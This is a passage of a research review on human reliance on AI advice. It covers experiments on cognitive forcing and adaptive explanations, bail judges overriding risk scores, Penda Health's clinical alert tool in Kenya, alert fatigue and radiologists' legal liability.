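| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, with people following 48% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. But overall accuracy barely changed, because people also seem to have used fewer of the correct suggestions. On questions the AI got wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

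People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, although these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to give lower ratings for trust and liking. A company that chose the best-liked design could therefore end up with more over-reliance.

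A 30-second delay per decision would also add 50 minutes to 100 decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only when it is likely to improve the decision. The benefit may also be uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think improved their complete answers mainly if they enjoyed demanding mental work.

### Letting people adjust the answer

Cognitive forcing makes advice harder to accept, but people more readily accept an algorithm they know is imperfect if they can adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted high school students' rankings on a mathematics test, on a scale of 0 to 100. They knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 points on average, and they chose between using the model and relying entirely on their own forecasts.

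Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. This share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts. A second experiment, with 816 people, tested smaller adjustments. The share choosing the model rose from 47% with no adjustment to 71% with a limit of 10 or 5 points, and 68% with a limit of 2 points. People seem to have wanted some control over the forecasts, but not to have cared much about how much they got.

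Both groups became more accurate as a result, mainly because more people used the model. In a third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 points had an average error of 17.9 points, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. The model alone was off by 18.2 points, so the adjustments did not measurably improve on it.

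The limit on adjustments stops people from replacing a good forecast with a much worse one, but also from correcting a large error. Someone who knows that a student was ill on the day of the test can lower the forecast by only two points. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when people have important information that the model lacks. They did not separately measure how people responded to good and bad forecasts, so the experiments show that control increases the use of a generally superior model, but not that it helps people spot the model's errors.

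Letting people make small adjustments also makes them more willing to use advice from other people, so the reluctance it overcomes is not specific to machines. In a further experiment, it raised the share choosing an algorithm from 46% to 69% and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

The arrangements described so far are the same for every user, but some users need encouragement to consider the AI's advice and others need a reason to doubt it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an AI that changed its explanations based on how much the user trusted it.

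Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors who disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis rejected it 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. They accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

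When trust was below 5, the adaptive AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which the researchers call a counter-explanation. They tested each kind of explanation separately in three settings: doctors' diagnoses, science questions with a well-calibrated AI, and science questions with an overconfident one.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
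|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the targeted error | 13–31% (under-reliance) | 10–23% (over-reliance) |
| Reduction in both errors combined | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Improvement in accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

These results cover only decisions made when trust was low or high and the person and the AI initially disagreed. The effect across all decisions was smaller. The paper's headline figures, up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy, are the best results from two different experiments.

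Even so, the table is good evidence that a change in presentation can reduce both errors at once. For both kinds of explanation, the largest reduction in the combined error was greater than any reduction in the targeted error. So in at least one setting, supporting explanations must also have reduced over-reliance, and counter-explanations must also have reduced under-reliance. Using both kinds in the same session gave the best overall results.

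People benefited less when the AI gave the same kind of explanation for every problem, and doctors were less accurate overall when they always saw supporting explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested 10-second delays on science questions. Making people wait before they could accept the advice helped when their trust was high, but showing an "AI is thinking" message when their trust was low did not make them more receptive.

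Each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Explanations can also change a person's later trust, so the low-trust moments compared across groups may have come from different kinds of people. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, adaptive explanations raised laypeople's accuracy at moments of low or high trust from 58% to 68%.

This method would be hard to use outside an experiment, because few people would rate their trust after every answer. The researchers tried to infer trust from earlier answers and outcomes, but their estimates were too inaccurate to identify low or high trust reliably. High trust may also be justified if an AI is far more accurate than its user, and raising doubts whenever trust is high could then cause the user to reject correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that a system able to track trust could also be used to manipulate people, and recommend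 telling users that their trust is being tracked.

### Practice with known answers

Learning the correct answer after each problem did not prevent these mistakes. One difficulty is that a short run of results is a poor guide to an AI's accuracy. An AI that is right 71% of the time, as the well-calibrated one was, has about a 15% chance of getting at least three of the next five questions wrong. Someone who judges it by those five answers will trust it too little.

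When an AI rarely makes errors, trainees may not see any during practice. If it is right 95% of the time, there is a 21% chance that a trainee will see no errors in 30 practice cases. A trainer can add more errors so that trainees learn to recognise them, but should also explain how rare they are in normal use. Otherwise the training could make people too suspicious of the AI.

Feedback on an AI's overall performance can be useful if people can then use the AI without giving up control. In the third forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people made or viewed ten forecasts, learned the average error, and chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model, usually with adjustments. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had had to accept its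 forecasts. However, the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how accurate they were.

Practice seems to help most when people learn something they can apply to the next case, as the quiz teams and Google's fact-checkers did. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompting doctors to think while they were deciding improved accuracy more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

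### Dividing the work

Another option is to reduce how often people have to weigh an AI's answer against their own. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher and co-founder of a radiology AI company, and the cardiologist Eric Topol. They suggest three arrangements:

- The AI does preparatory work, such as finding relevant history in the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
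- The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they work together on the rest.

Hospitals could combine these approaches. Rajpurkar gives the example of a trauma centre where an AI processes chest X-rays first overnight, but radiologists read them first when they are teaching.

Assigning each case entirely to either the AI or the radiologist is the only arrangement that fully avoids the problem of combining two opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues' estimates support doing this for many chest X-rays. In the other two arrangements, someone still has to check the AI's work. For example, if the AI's summary of a patient's records omits an earlier cancer, the radiologist may not notice and may base an otherwise sound interpretation of the scan on an incomplete history.

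One objection to letting AI work alone is that it may be unclear who is responsible for its mistakes. *Beyond autonomy*, a medical perspective article, argues against fully autonomous medical AI and for AI that supports clinicians and preserves their judgment. It points out that Google's AMIE surpassed primary care doctors on 30 of 32 criteria, but in a text-only test with no real patients and no responsibility for their care. If a hospital lets an AI read 5,000 X-rays alone and it is right on 99% of them, 50 patients will receive a wrong result that no doctor has checked. Doctors might make more mistakes on the same X-rays, but patients would know who was responsible.

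Another objection is that doctors could lose skills. Everett and colleagues list this, along with weaker independent reasoning, among the risks of relying too much on AI. If an AI takes the easy cases, trainees will see fewer normal scans and may find it harder to recognise abnormal ones. Radiologists could keep reading a random sample of the AI's cases without seeing its answers. This would give them some practice and help the hospital detect the AI's errors, but it would take some of the time saved.

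### Which designs help people use correct advice

Most of these designs either trade one kind of error for the other or lack the data to show their effect on both.

| Design | Use of correct advice | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown before a first judgment (Fogliato and colleagues) | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Probably lower | Lower |
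| Permission to adjust forecasts (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Use of the model rose overall | Not measured separately |
| Supporting explanation at low trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Higher | Lower in at least one setting |
| Counter-explanation at high trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Higher in at least one setting | Lower |

Adaptive explanations have the best evidence of helping people use correct advice without accepting more wrong advice, but that evidence comes from small groups who reported their trust after every problem. Google's display of quotations and search results had a similar effect on difficult factual claims, at least until the people using it became more skilled.

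When a design reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whether it helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, forcing people to think raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, forcing people to think would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 2.6 points.

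## Records of AI advice in real workplaces

Courts and clinics have records of people using AI advice for months or years to make decisions that could put someone in jail or leave a sick child untreated. These records also reflect habit and fatigue, which seldom develop in a short experiment.

Workplace records can also show when nobody considered correct advice. Experimenters usually put the advice in front of participants, but a busy doctor may never open it. A doctor who opens it may reject it, or accept it and still not carry it out. Hospitals need to know which of these happened, because a better explanation won't help a doctor who never opens the advice.

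### Outcomes that nobody sees

The main problem with these records is selective labels, which means that researchers see only the outcome of the choice someone made. For example, a court learns whether a defendant released before trial turned up for the hearing and stayed out of trouble, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Court records may not show whether a judge's overrides of an algorithm prevented misconduct or caused it. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. A judge releases 80 of them, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or are arrested again. The judge detains the other 20 and instead releases 20 people the algorithm would have detained, 6 of whom also miss a court date or are arrested again. That makes 18 cases of misconduct. Following the algorithm would have led to the same 12 cases plus any among the 20 detained defendants,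 for a total of 12 to 32. The judge's overrides could therefore have prevented up to 14 cases or caused up to 6.

The 20 detained defendants might have behaved differently from the 80 who went free, because the judge may have had good reason to detain them.

Researchers can get around this problem when a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random. The judges then see similar defendants, but some release more than others. Suppose that judges who release 80% of the defendants the algorithm would release see misconduct in 15% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 15.5%. If the trend continues, a judge who released them all would see it in 16%. Following the algorithm would have led to about 16 cases of misconduct, two fewer than the judge's 18. This estimate is most reliable when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group.

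### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The judges received a report with the scores, the facts behind them, and information the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges. They usually decided from this report before the hearing began.

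The judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The algorithm still influenced their decisions somewhat, since the share of defendants released fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

A judge may override the algorithm because they disagree about who is risky, or because they want to release more or fewer people overall. To isolate disagreements about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

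The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Their backgrounds and experience were similar to their colleagues', although fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants, but they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

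The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The better judges showed no such drop. They seem to have recognised real exceptions, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, while most of their colleagues mistook ordinary cases for exceptions.

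A court could not easily use these results to decide which judges may override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. The results also depend on the assumption that the judges were trying to prevent misconduct, the only aim the law allows them at this stage. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests as misconduct, so the judges were probably not just trying to prevent one at the expense of the other.

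Unobserved outcomes greatly limit what such a study can conclude. Without using the random assignment of judges, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

### Risk scores in sentencing

Judges may pursue several aims at once when sentencing, so it is harder to call a departure from a risk score a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores in sentencing for serious crimes. The scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, the judges appeared to use the scores less.

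The judges were also consistently lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. In the 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges departed from the scores in this way because they had other objectives. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may still have understood the score.

It is less clear why use of the scores declined. People in laboratory experiments abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but a judge may not learn for years, or ever, whether a defendant reoffended. Use may have declined simply because the scores were no longer new.

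*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk tool for sentencing and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". The study attributes this to organisational causes rather than distrust of algorithms. These causes include local customs for the reports judges receive before sentencing, and changes the state's sentencing commission made to the tool after years of resistance.

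A decision may match a risk score even when the score had little influence on it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A recommendation can also change a judge's decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because the recommendations shielded judges from blame for mistakes.

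### Staff who noticed faulty scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline were better at overriding an algorithm than most of the bail judges were. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a tool whose risk scores help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show the wrong score in some cases, and staff were more likely to override its recommendation in those cases than when it had calculated the score correctly.

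Because of the fault, the researchers could also identify bad advice without knowing what later happened to the child, by comparing the score staff saw with the one the tool should have shown. This avoids much of the selective labels problem. But a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a particular child, and the comparison cannot show whether staff noticed those errors.

The hotline staff probably had an easier task than the judges. A score distorted by a fault may conflict with the rest of the file, so someone who reads the file can notice the error. Most of the bail judges, by contrast, were trying to improve on a score that was working as intended.

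### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best records of how health workers use an LLM come from Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Penda relies mainly on clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. In 2024, Penda gave them an LLM tool that commented on a case when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on its advice even when it was correct.

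Penda then redesigned the tool, called AI Consult, to check the clinician's notes automatically during the visit. If it finds nothing wrong, it shows a green tick. For a moderate concern, it shows a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore. For a serious concern, it shows a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can still reject the advice. The tool's LLM was GPT-4o.

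*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to an AI decision support tool. For the others, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had access, looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits.

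| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda found that at first 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts. Managers checked the alerts and found that most were good.

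Penda then began actively promoting the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used it, staff discussed real cases where an alert had improved care, and clinicians who ignored alerts received coaching. Penda also told clinicians how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

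Some of the improvement may have come from a faster tool rather than from active promotion. During the first month, Penda found that the tool had become very slow when many clinicians used it at once, and sped it up so that answers arrived in under three seconds on average. The study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

Clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but did not fall among those who couldn't. A measure such as RAIR would not capture this benefit, because it counts only corrections a person accepts after making a mistake.

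The fall in errors may partly reflect better record-keeping, because the doctors judged only the written notes and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Errors also remained common. The reported figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

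### Whether patients got better

A later randomised trial in the same network tested whether the tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

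Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but this could be due to chance. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. But experts who reviewed 2,000 visits judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often when the clinician had the tool.

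The two studies are compatible because many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so correcting a mistake will often make no difference to how they feel two weeks later. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool. It began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the alerts, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

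### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

Penda's redesigned tool appears automatically, but doctors have to open many hospital systems themselves. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of one such system, SHAKED, in a busy emergency department. The trial was published in *Nature Medicine*. SHAKED combines several LLMs. The trial covered 1,138 patients across two parallel units, one of which had access to the system. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

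Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% of cases over the trial. Each additional hour on shift also reduced a doctor's odds of opening it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 39% after four hours and 14% after eight. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue during shifts, but doctors tire during a shift in the first week as well as in the fourth, so average use should have stayed about the same unless shifts grew longer or busier. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the system was seldom worth the time. The hourly decline may also have causes other than tiredness, because later hours may be more crowded.

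Doctors may lose little by skipping an accurate system, because its output can be clinically appropriate without adding to what they already know. The doctors seem to have used SHAKED selectively, since the odds that they used it were about three times as high when they needed to consult radiology. If they opened it mainly when they were unsure, they may have skipped the cases where it would have helped least. The usage figures alone are not enough to determine this, because they do not show how often the unopened advice would have corrected a mistake.

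*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses used an AI tool to decide how urgently patients needed care. The nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

### Alert fatigue

Advice can be shown automatically, but people who see too many unhelpful alerts stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The physicians' website that published Castro's *AI adoption in health care stalls on trust, not resistance* (2026) advertises a podcast on why doctors ignore "up to 96 percent" of the alerts in electronic health records. That figure is a maximum from a headline, not a typical rate, and many such alerts come from simple rules, such as those that warn about drug interactions, rather than from AI.

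A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are making mistakes. If only 4 alerts in 100 matter, a doctor who acts on those 4 and overrides the other 96 has made no mistakes. Another doctor who overrides 96 at random will have the same override rate but miss nearly all of the 4 that matter.

Ignoring every alert can be a reasonable way to save time when few are useful. Suppose an alert takes 15 seconds to read. If one in 50 is useful, a doctor has to read for more than 12 minutes on average to find a useful one, compared with 75 seconds if one in five is useful. But a doctor who ignores every alert will also miss the useful ones, including some that could save a life.

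Penda dealt with this mainly by changing what triggered a red alert. In early tests, the tool interrupted clinicians too often about details missing from the patient's history. Its requests were reasonable, but to meet them all, clinicians would have had to write much fuller notes than they were used to, so Penda relaxed the rule. Penda also fixed a bug that made the tool check unfinished notes whenever a clinician acknowledged an earlier alert, which could produce a series of pointless pop-ups.

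Even the green tick had a practical purpose. Without it, clinicians waited to see whether an alert was on its way.

A tool that gives fewer alerts misses more errors. In Korom and colleagues' study, the doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green one. A stricter tool would have caught some of the errors in the visits that ended with a green signal, but it would also have interrupted more often.

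When most alerts are sound, clinicians take them more seriously than the 96% figure suggests. In the later Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

### Never opened, rejected or not carried out

An override rate and the share of visits that end with an unresolved red alert both combine failures that need different remedies. Korom and colleagues note that a clinician may not have seen the alert, may not have read it, or may have decided not to follow it.

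In the first Kenyan study, an infant with a fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool had recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. At that time, red alerts did not always appear, and the software did not record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning. If it never appeared, telling clinicians to take alerts more seriously would not solve the problem.

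| What happened to the advice | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened it | Emergency doctors late in a shift | Show it automatically, but only when it matters |
| Someone read it and rejected it | Bail judges who overrode the risk score | Give feedback on how past overrides turned out |
| Someone accepted it but did not carry it out | Clinicians who had already sent the patient for medicine | Give the advice earlier, or to someone who can act on it |

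Selective labels make the feedback in the second row hard to provide. A bail judge can learn what happened to the people they released, but not whether those they detained would have caused trouble. A judge who detains too many people will therefore see few of their mistakes.

Clinicians may not follow advice they agree with if it arrives too late. Penda first considered running its check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. Other clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda moved the check earlier in the visit and coached clinicians to write notes as they went.

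Clinicians may also carry out only part of the advice. The experts in the later trial reviewed clinicians' responses to the 1,000 red alerts and considered 716 unjustified. Clinicians had rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they had followed it to some extent in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. Agweyu and colleagues do not report why, but some clinicians may have disagreed with part of the advice, and others may have lacked the time or a suitable drug.

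Hospitals can sometimes send the advice directly to people whose job is to act on it. The American hospital group RWJBarnabas Health uses an algorithm that predicts when a patient is deteriorating and now automatically alerts the rapid response team. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that this reduced mortality by 18%. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the result more cautiously as an association, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. The teams also responded to more calls, and if too many of those are false alarms, they may develop alert fatigue themselves.

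## Reasons users give, and the pressure of liability

Workplace records can show that a clinician rejected an alert, but they seldom show why. Researchers who watch people at work or ask them about it have found several reasons why people set aside advice they may believe. For example, checking the advice may take too long, or the person who signs the decision may not know how to defend it.

### Radiologists who could not see the AI's reasons

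For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months in a large American teaching hospital, where they watched 40 radiologists in three departments make more than 1,000 diagnoses. One department used AI to look for lung cancer on CT scans, another to look for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third to estimate children's bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is, from hand X-rays. The radiologists formed their own view before opening the AI's result, which came without reasons. The AI's result differed from theirs in most cases.

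Only the lung radiologists regularly investigated differences between their own readings and the AI's. They zoomed in on each spot the AI had marked, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans, and they often revised their diagnosis. One examined three spots that the AI had marked and he had not, and accepted two. Another said, "It's worth the extra time in my mind."

The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per patient. They usually glanced at the areas the AI had marked and dismissed them. They would not cancel a biopsy just because the AI had left a worrying area unmarked. The bone-age radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, and rarely changed their minds. Their textbook had one standard image for each year of age, but the AI gave figures such as 11 years 8 months. One radiologist said she would have no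 answer if someone asked how she knew such an exact age.

Attitudes to AI were similarly positive in all three departments, so general distrust does not explain the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists do the extra work if the AI can reduce their uncertainty, they have time, and their images give them enough to examine. The lung radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, so a mark helped by showing them where to look, and they could check it in many ways on a CT scan. The breast radiologists found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was malignant, and an unexplained mark did little to help them decide. The bone-age radiologists were fairly sure of their answers before they saw the AI's. The pattern resembles the maze experiments, in which people caught more of the AI's errors when checking was easy.

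The departments differed in several ways, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of any one difference. They also did not know which diagnoses were right, so they could not count how many correct results the radiologists had rejected.

### What doctors and patients look for

Doctors can rate an LLM's reasoning highly when they judge it outside their own work. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs and eight physicians analyse nine clinical cases by questioning a simulated patient and proposing a diagnosis and treatment. Another 37 physicians then ranked the analyses. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 ranked highest, just ahead of senior specialists in the relevant field. Physicians working outside their field ranked below all the LLMs.

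In interviews, a separate group of 11 physicians said that a correct diagnosis mattered most, but that they also wanted to see a logical series of questions leading to it. The 37 physicians scored each analysis on seven such criteria. A weighted sum of the scores correctly predicted 86% of the time which of two analyses a physician would rank higher. This suggests that the criteria reflect what physicians value, although the physicians may have given high scores to analyses they already preferred.

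The physicians were more impressed by the LLMs that did better on medical benchmarks, but with diminishing returns, so a developer may gain little acceptance by raising an already high test score. However, the physicians had an easier task than they would in a clinic because they could see a reference answer beside each analysis. The study measured their opinion of the LLMs' work but did not test whether they would have given up their own diagnosis for it.

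Patients sometimes use an LLM to decide whether to accept a doctor's advice. For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep diaries for four weeks. Of the 587 entries about consultations, 478 involved only LLMs, 80 involved both LLMs and clinicians, and 29 involved only clinicians. When an LLM agreed with the doctor, patients felt more confident and followed the doctor's advice. When it disagreed, they compared the two opinions and sometimes challenged the doctor.

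One patient's doctor recommended light and ozone therapy. An LLM told the patient that one seven-day round was enough and that more could damage the tissue, so she decided to stop after one. Her doctor later agreed that this was a reasonable option. Another patient's doctor said she had to book surgery that day or lose the bed, but she wanted to discuss it with an LLM and her family first. The diaries do not show whether such choices were medically sound.

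Patients also described social reasons for turning to an LLM. One said she could ask it very detailed questions without worrying that it would dismiss them, whereas some doctors seemed impatient. Others complained that an LLM contradicted its earlier advice or gave long analyses with no clear conclusion. These patients were mostly young women who already used LLMs. The researchers paid them $1.50 for each day on which they reported a consultation, which may have encouraged them to consult more often.

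### Trusting the AI when it agrees

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and used an AI that looks for bleeding in the skull. About half (50.8%) said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

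Distrusting an AI result that conflicts with one's own reading can be reasonable if bleeding is uncommon, even though an AI can correct a mistake only by disagreeing. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 patients have a bleed and a radiologist misses 10 of them. The AI flags 9 of those 10, but also 90 of the 1,800 patients without a bleed. If the radiologist raises no false alarms, 99 flags will conflict with the radiologist's readings, and only 9 of those, or one in eleven, will be right. Any such flag is therefore probably wrong, but the radiologist should still look again because a missed bleed can be fatal.

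In the survey, only 18.5% of the radiologists considered false alarms rare enough to be acceptable, and some said the AI's result arrived after they had finished their report. Surveys and interviews can also reveal social pressures, such as fear of a lawsuit, that do not appear in a record of decisions.

But people cannot reliably report how much weight they gave the advice. A radiologist who says they distrust conflicting results may still change a report after looking again. Another may trust the AI but hardly use it, as happened with the radiologists who considered CheXpert accurate. Only 6.2% of the surveyed radiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI found nothing, but others may have done so without realising it. To find out, researchers would have to compare each radiologist's survey answers with their readings.

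### The cost of contradicting a correct AI

"At the end of the day, you're still responsible," one of the lung radiologists told Lebovitz and colleagues. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In the survey of remote radiologists, 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four surveys in which between 12% and 85% of respondents raised accountability for misdiagnosis as a concern.

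Responsibility can push a doctor to ignore AI advice or to follow it. The bone-age radiologist had a reason to ignore the AI's figure because they could not explain it, but a radiologist who fears having to justify rejecting a warning has a reason to follow it.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, reports evidence that the second fear is justified. The evidence comes from a study led by Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. The researchers asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits (*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Brown University, 2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after treatment was delayed.

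The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI makes mistakes. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
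| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, with figures on how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it. Bernstein suggests that without this information, people tend to assume AI is always right.

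Hindsight probably matters too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to the jury. An AI's mark on the scan makes the miss even harder to excuse, because it shows that the radiologist was warned before the patient came to harm.

These results give radiologists a reason to act on an AI's warnings, but little reason to accept its reassurance. When the AI agreed with the radiologist, the share siding with the patient fell by only about six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A radiologist can avoid the penalty for contradicting the AI by ordering another test whenever it flags something. In the invented example, that would mean 99 extra tests to find 9 bleeds, which may be worthwhile for a bleed in the brain but not for a less dangerous condition. Bernstein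 warns that such defensive medicine could raise costs and make patients anxious.

In these lawsuits, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. The study therefore shows the penalty for rejecting a correct warning, but not how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed an incorrect warning. Participants also judged a short written case, whereas a real jury hears opposing experts and then deliberates.

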